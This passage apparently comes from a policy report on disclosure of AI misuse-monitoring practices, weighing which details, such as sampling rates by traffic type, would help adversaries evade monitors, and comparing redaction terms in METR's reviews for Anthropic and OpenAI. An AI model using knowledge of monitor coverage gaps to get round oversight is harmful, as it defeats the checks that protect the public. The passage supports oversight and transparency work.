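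Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different information. An adversary gains little from learning about a gap the company has already closed, or from knowing the overall share of synthetic attacks that reaches a reviewer. A current list of sampling rates by type of traffic is much more useful to an adversary, and GovAI asks for such a list in its first recommendation.

Companies can show that list to outside reviewers, but the terms vary. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing text. In the OpenAI exercise, the company could redact whatever it considered sensitive, and METR had no independent right to describe what was removed. Readers can trust the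 first kind of review more because they know whether something important is missing. OpenAI has since arranged longer assessments by METR and three other organisations. Their scope includes monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Redaction can also go too far. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review a draft of the August report. The review criticized Anthropic for removing an informative incident entirely when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

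A provider could also publish a minimum level of coverage, such as examining at least 5% of every kind of traffic, and have an outside reviewer confirm it. Adversaries wouldn't learn where coverage was thinnest, and the public would know that no kind of traffic had been left out. Anthropic could not truthfully have made that promise about its biological classifiers while they were turned off for contractors.
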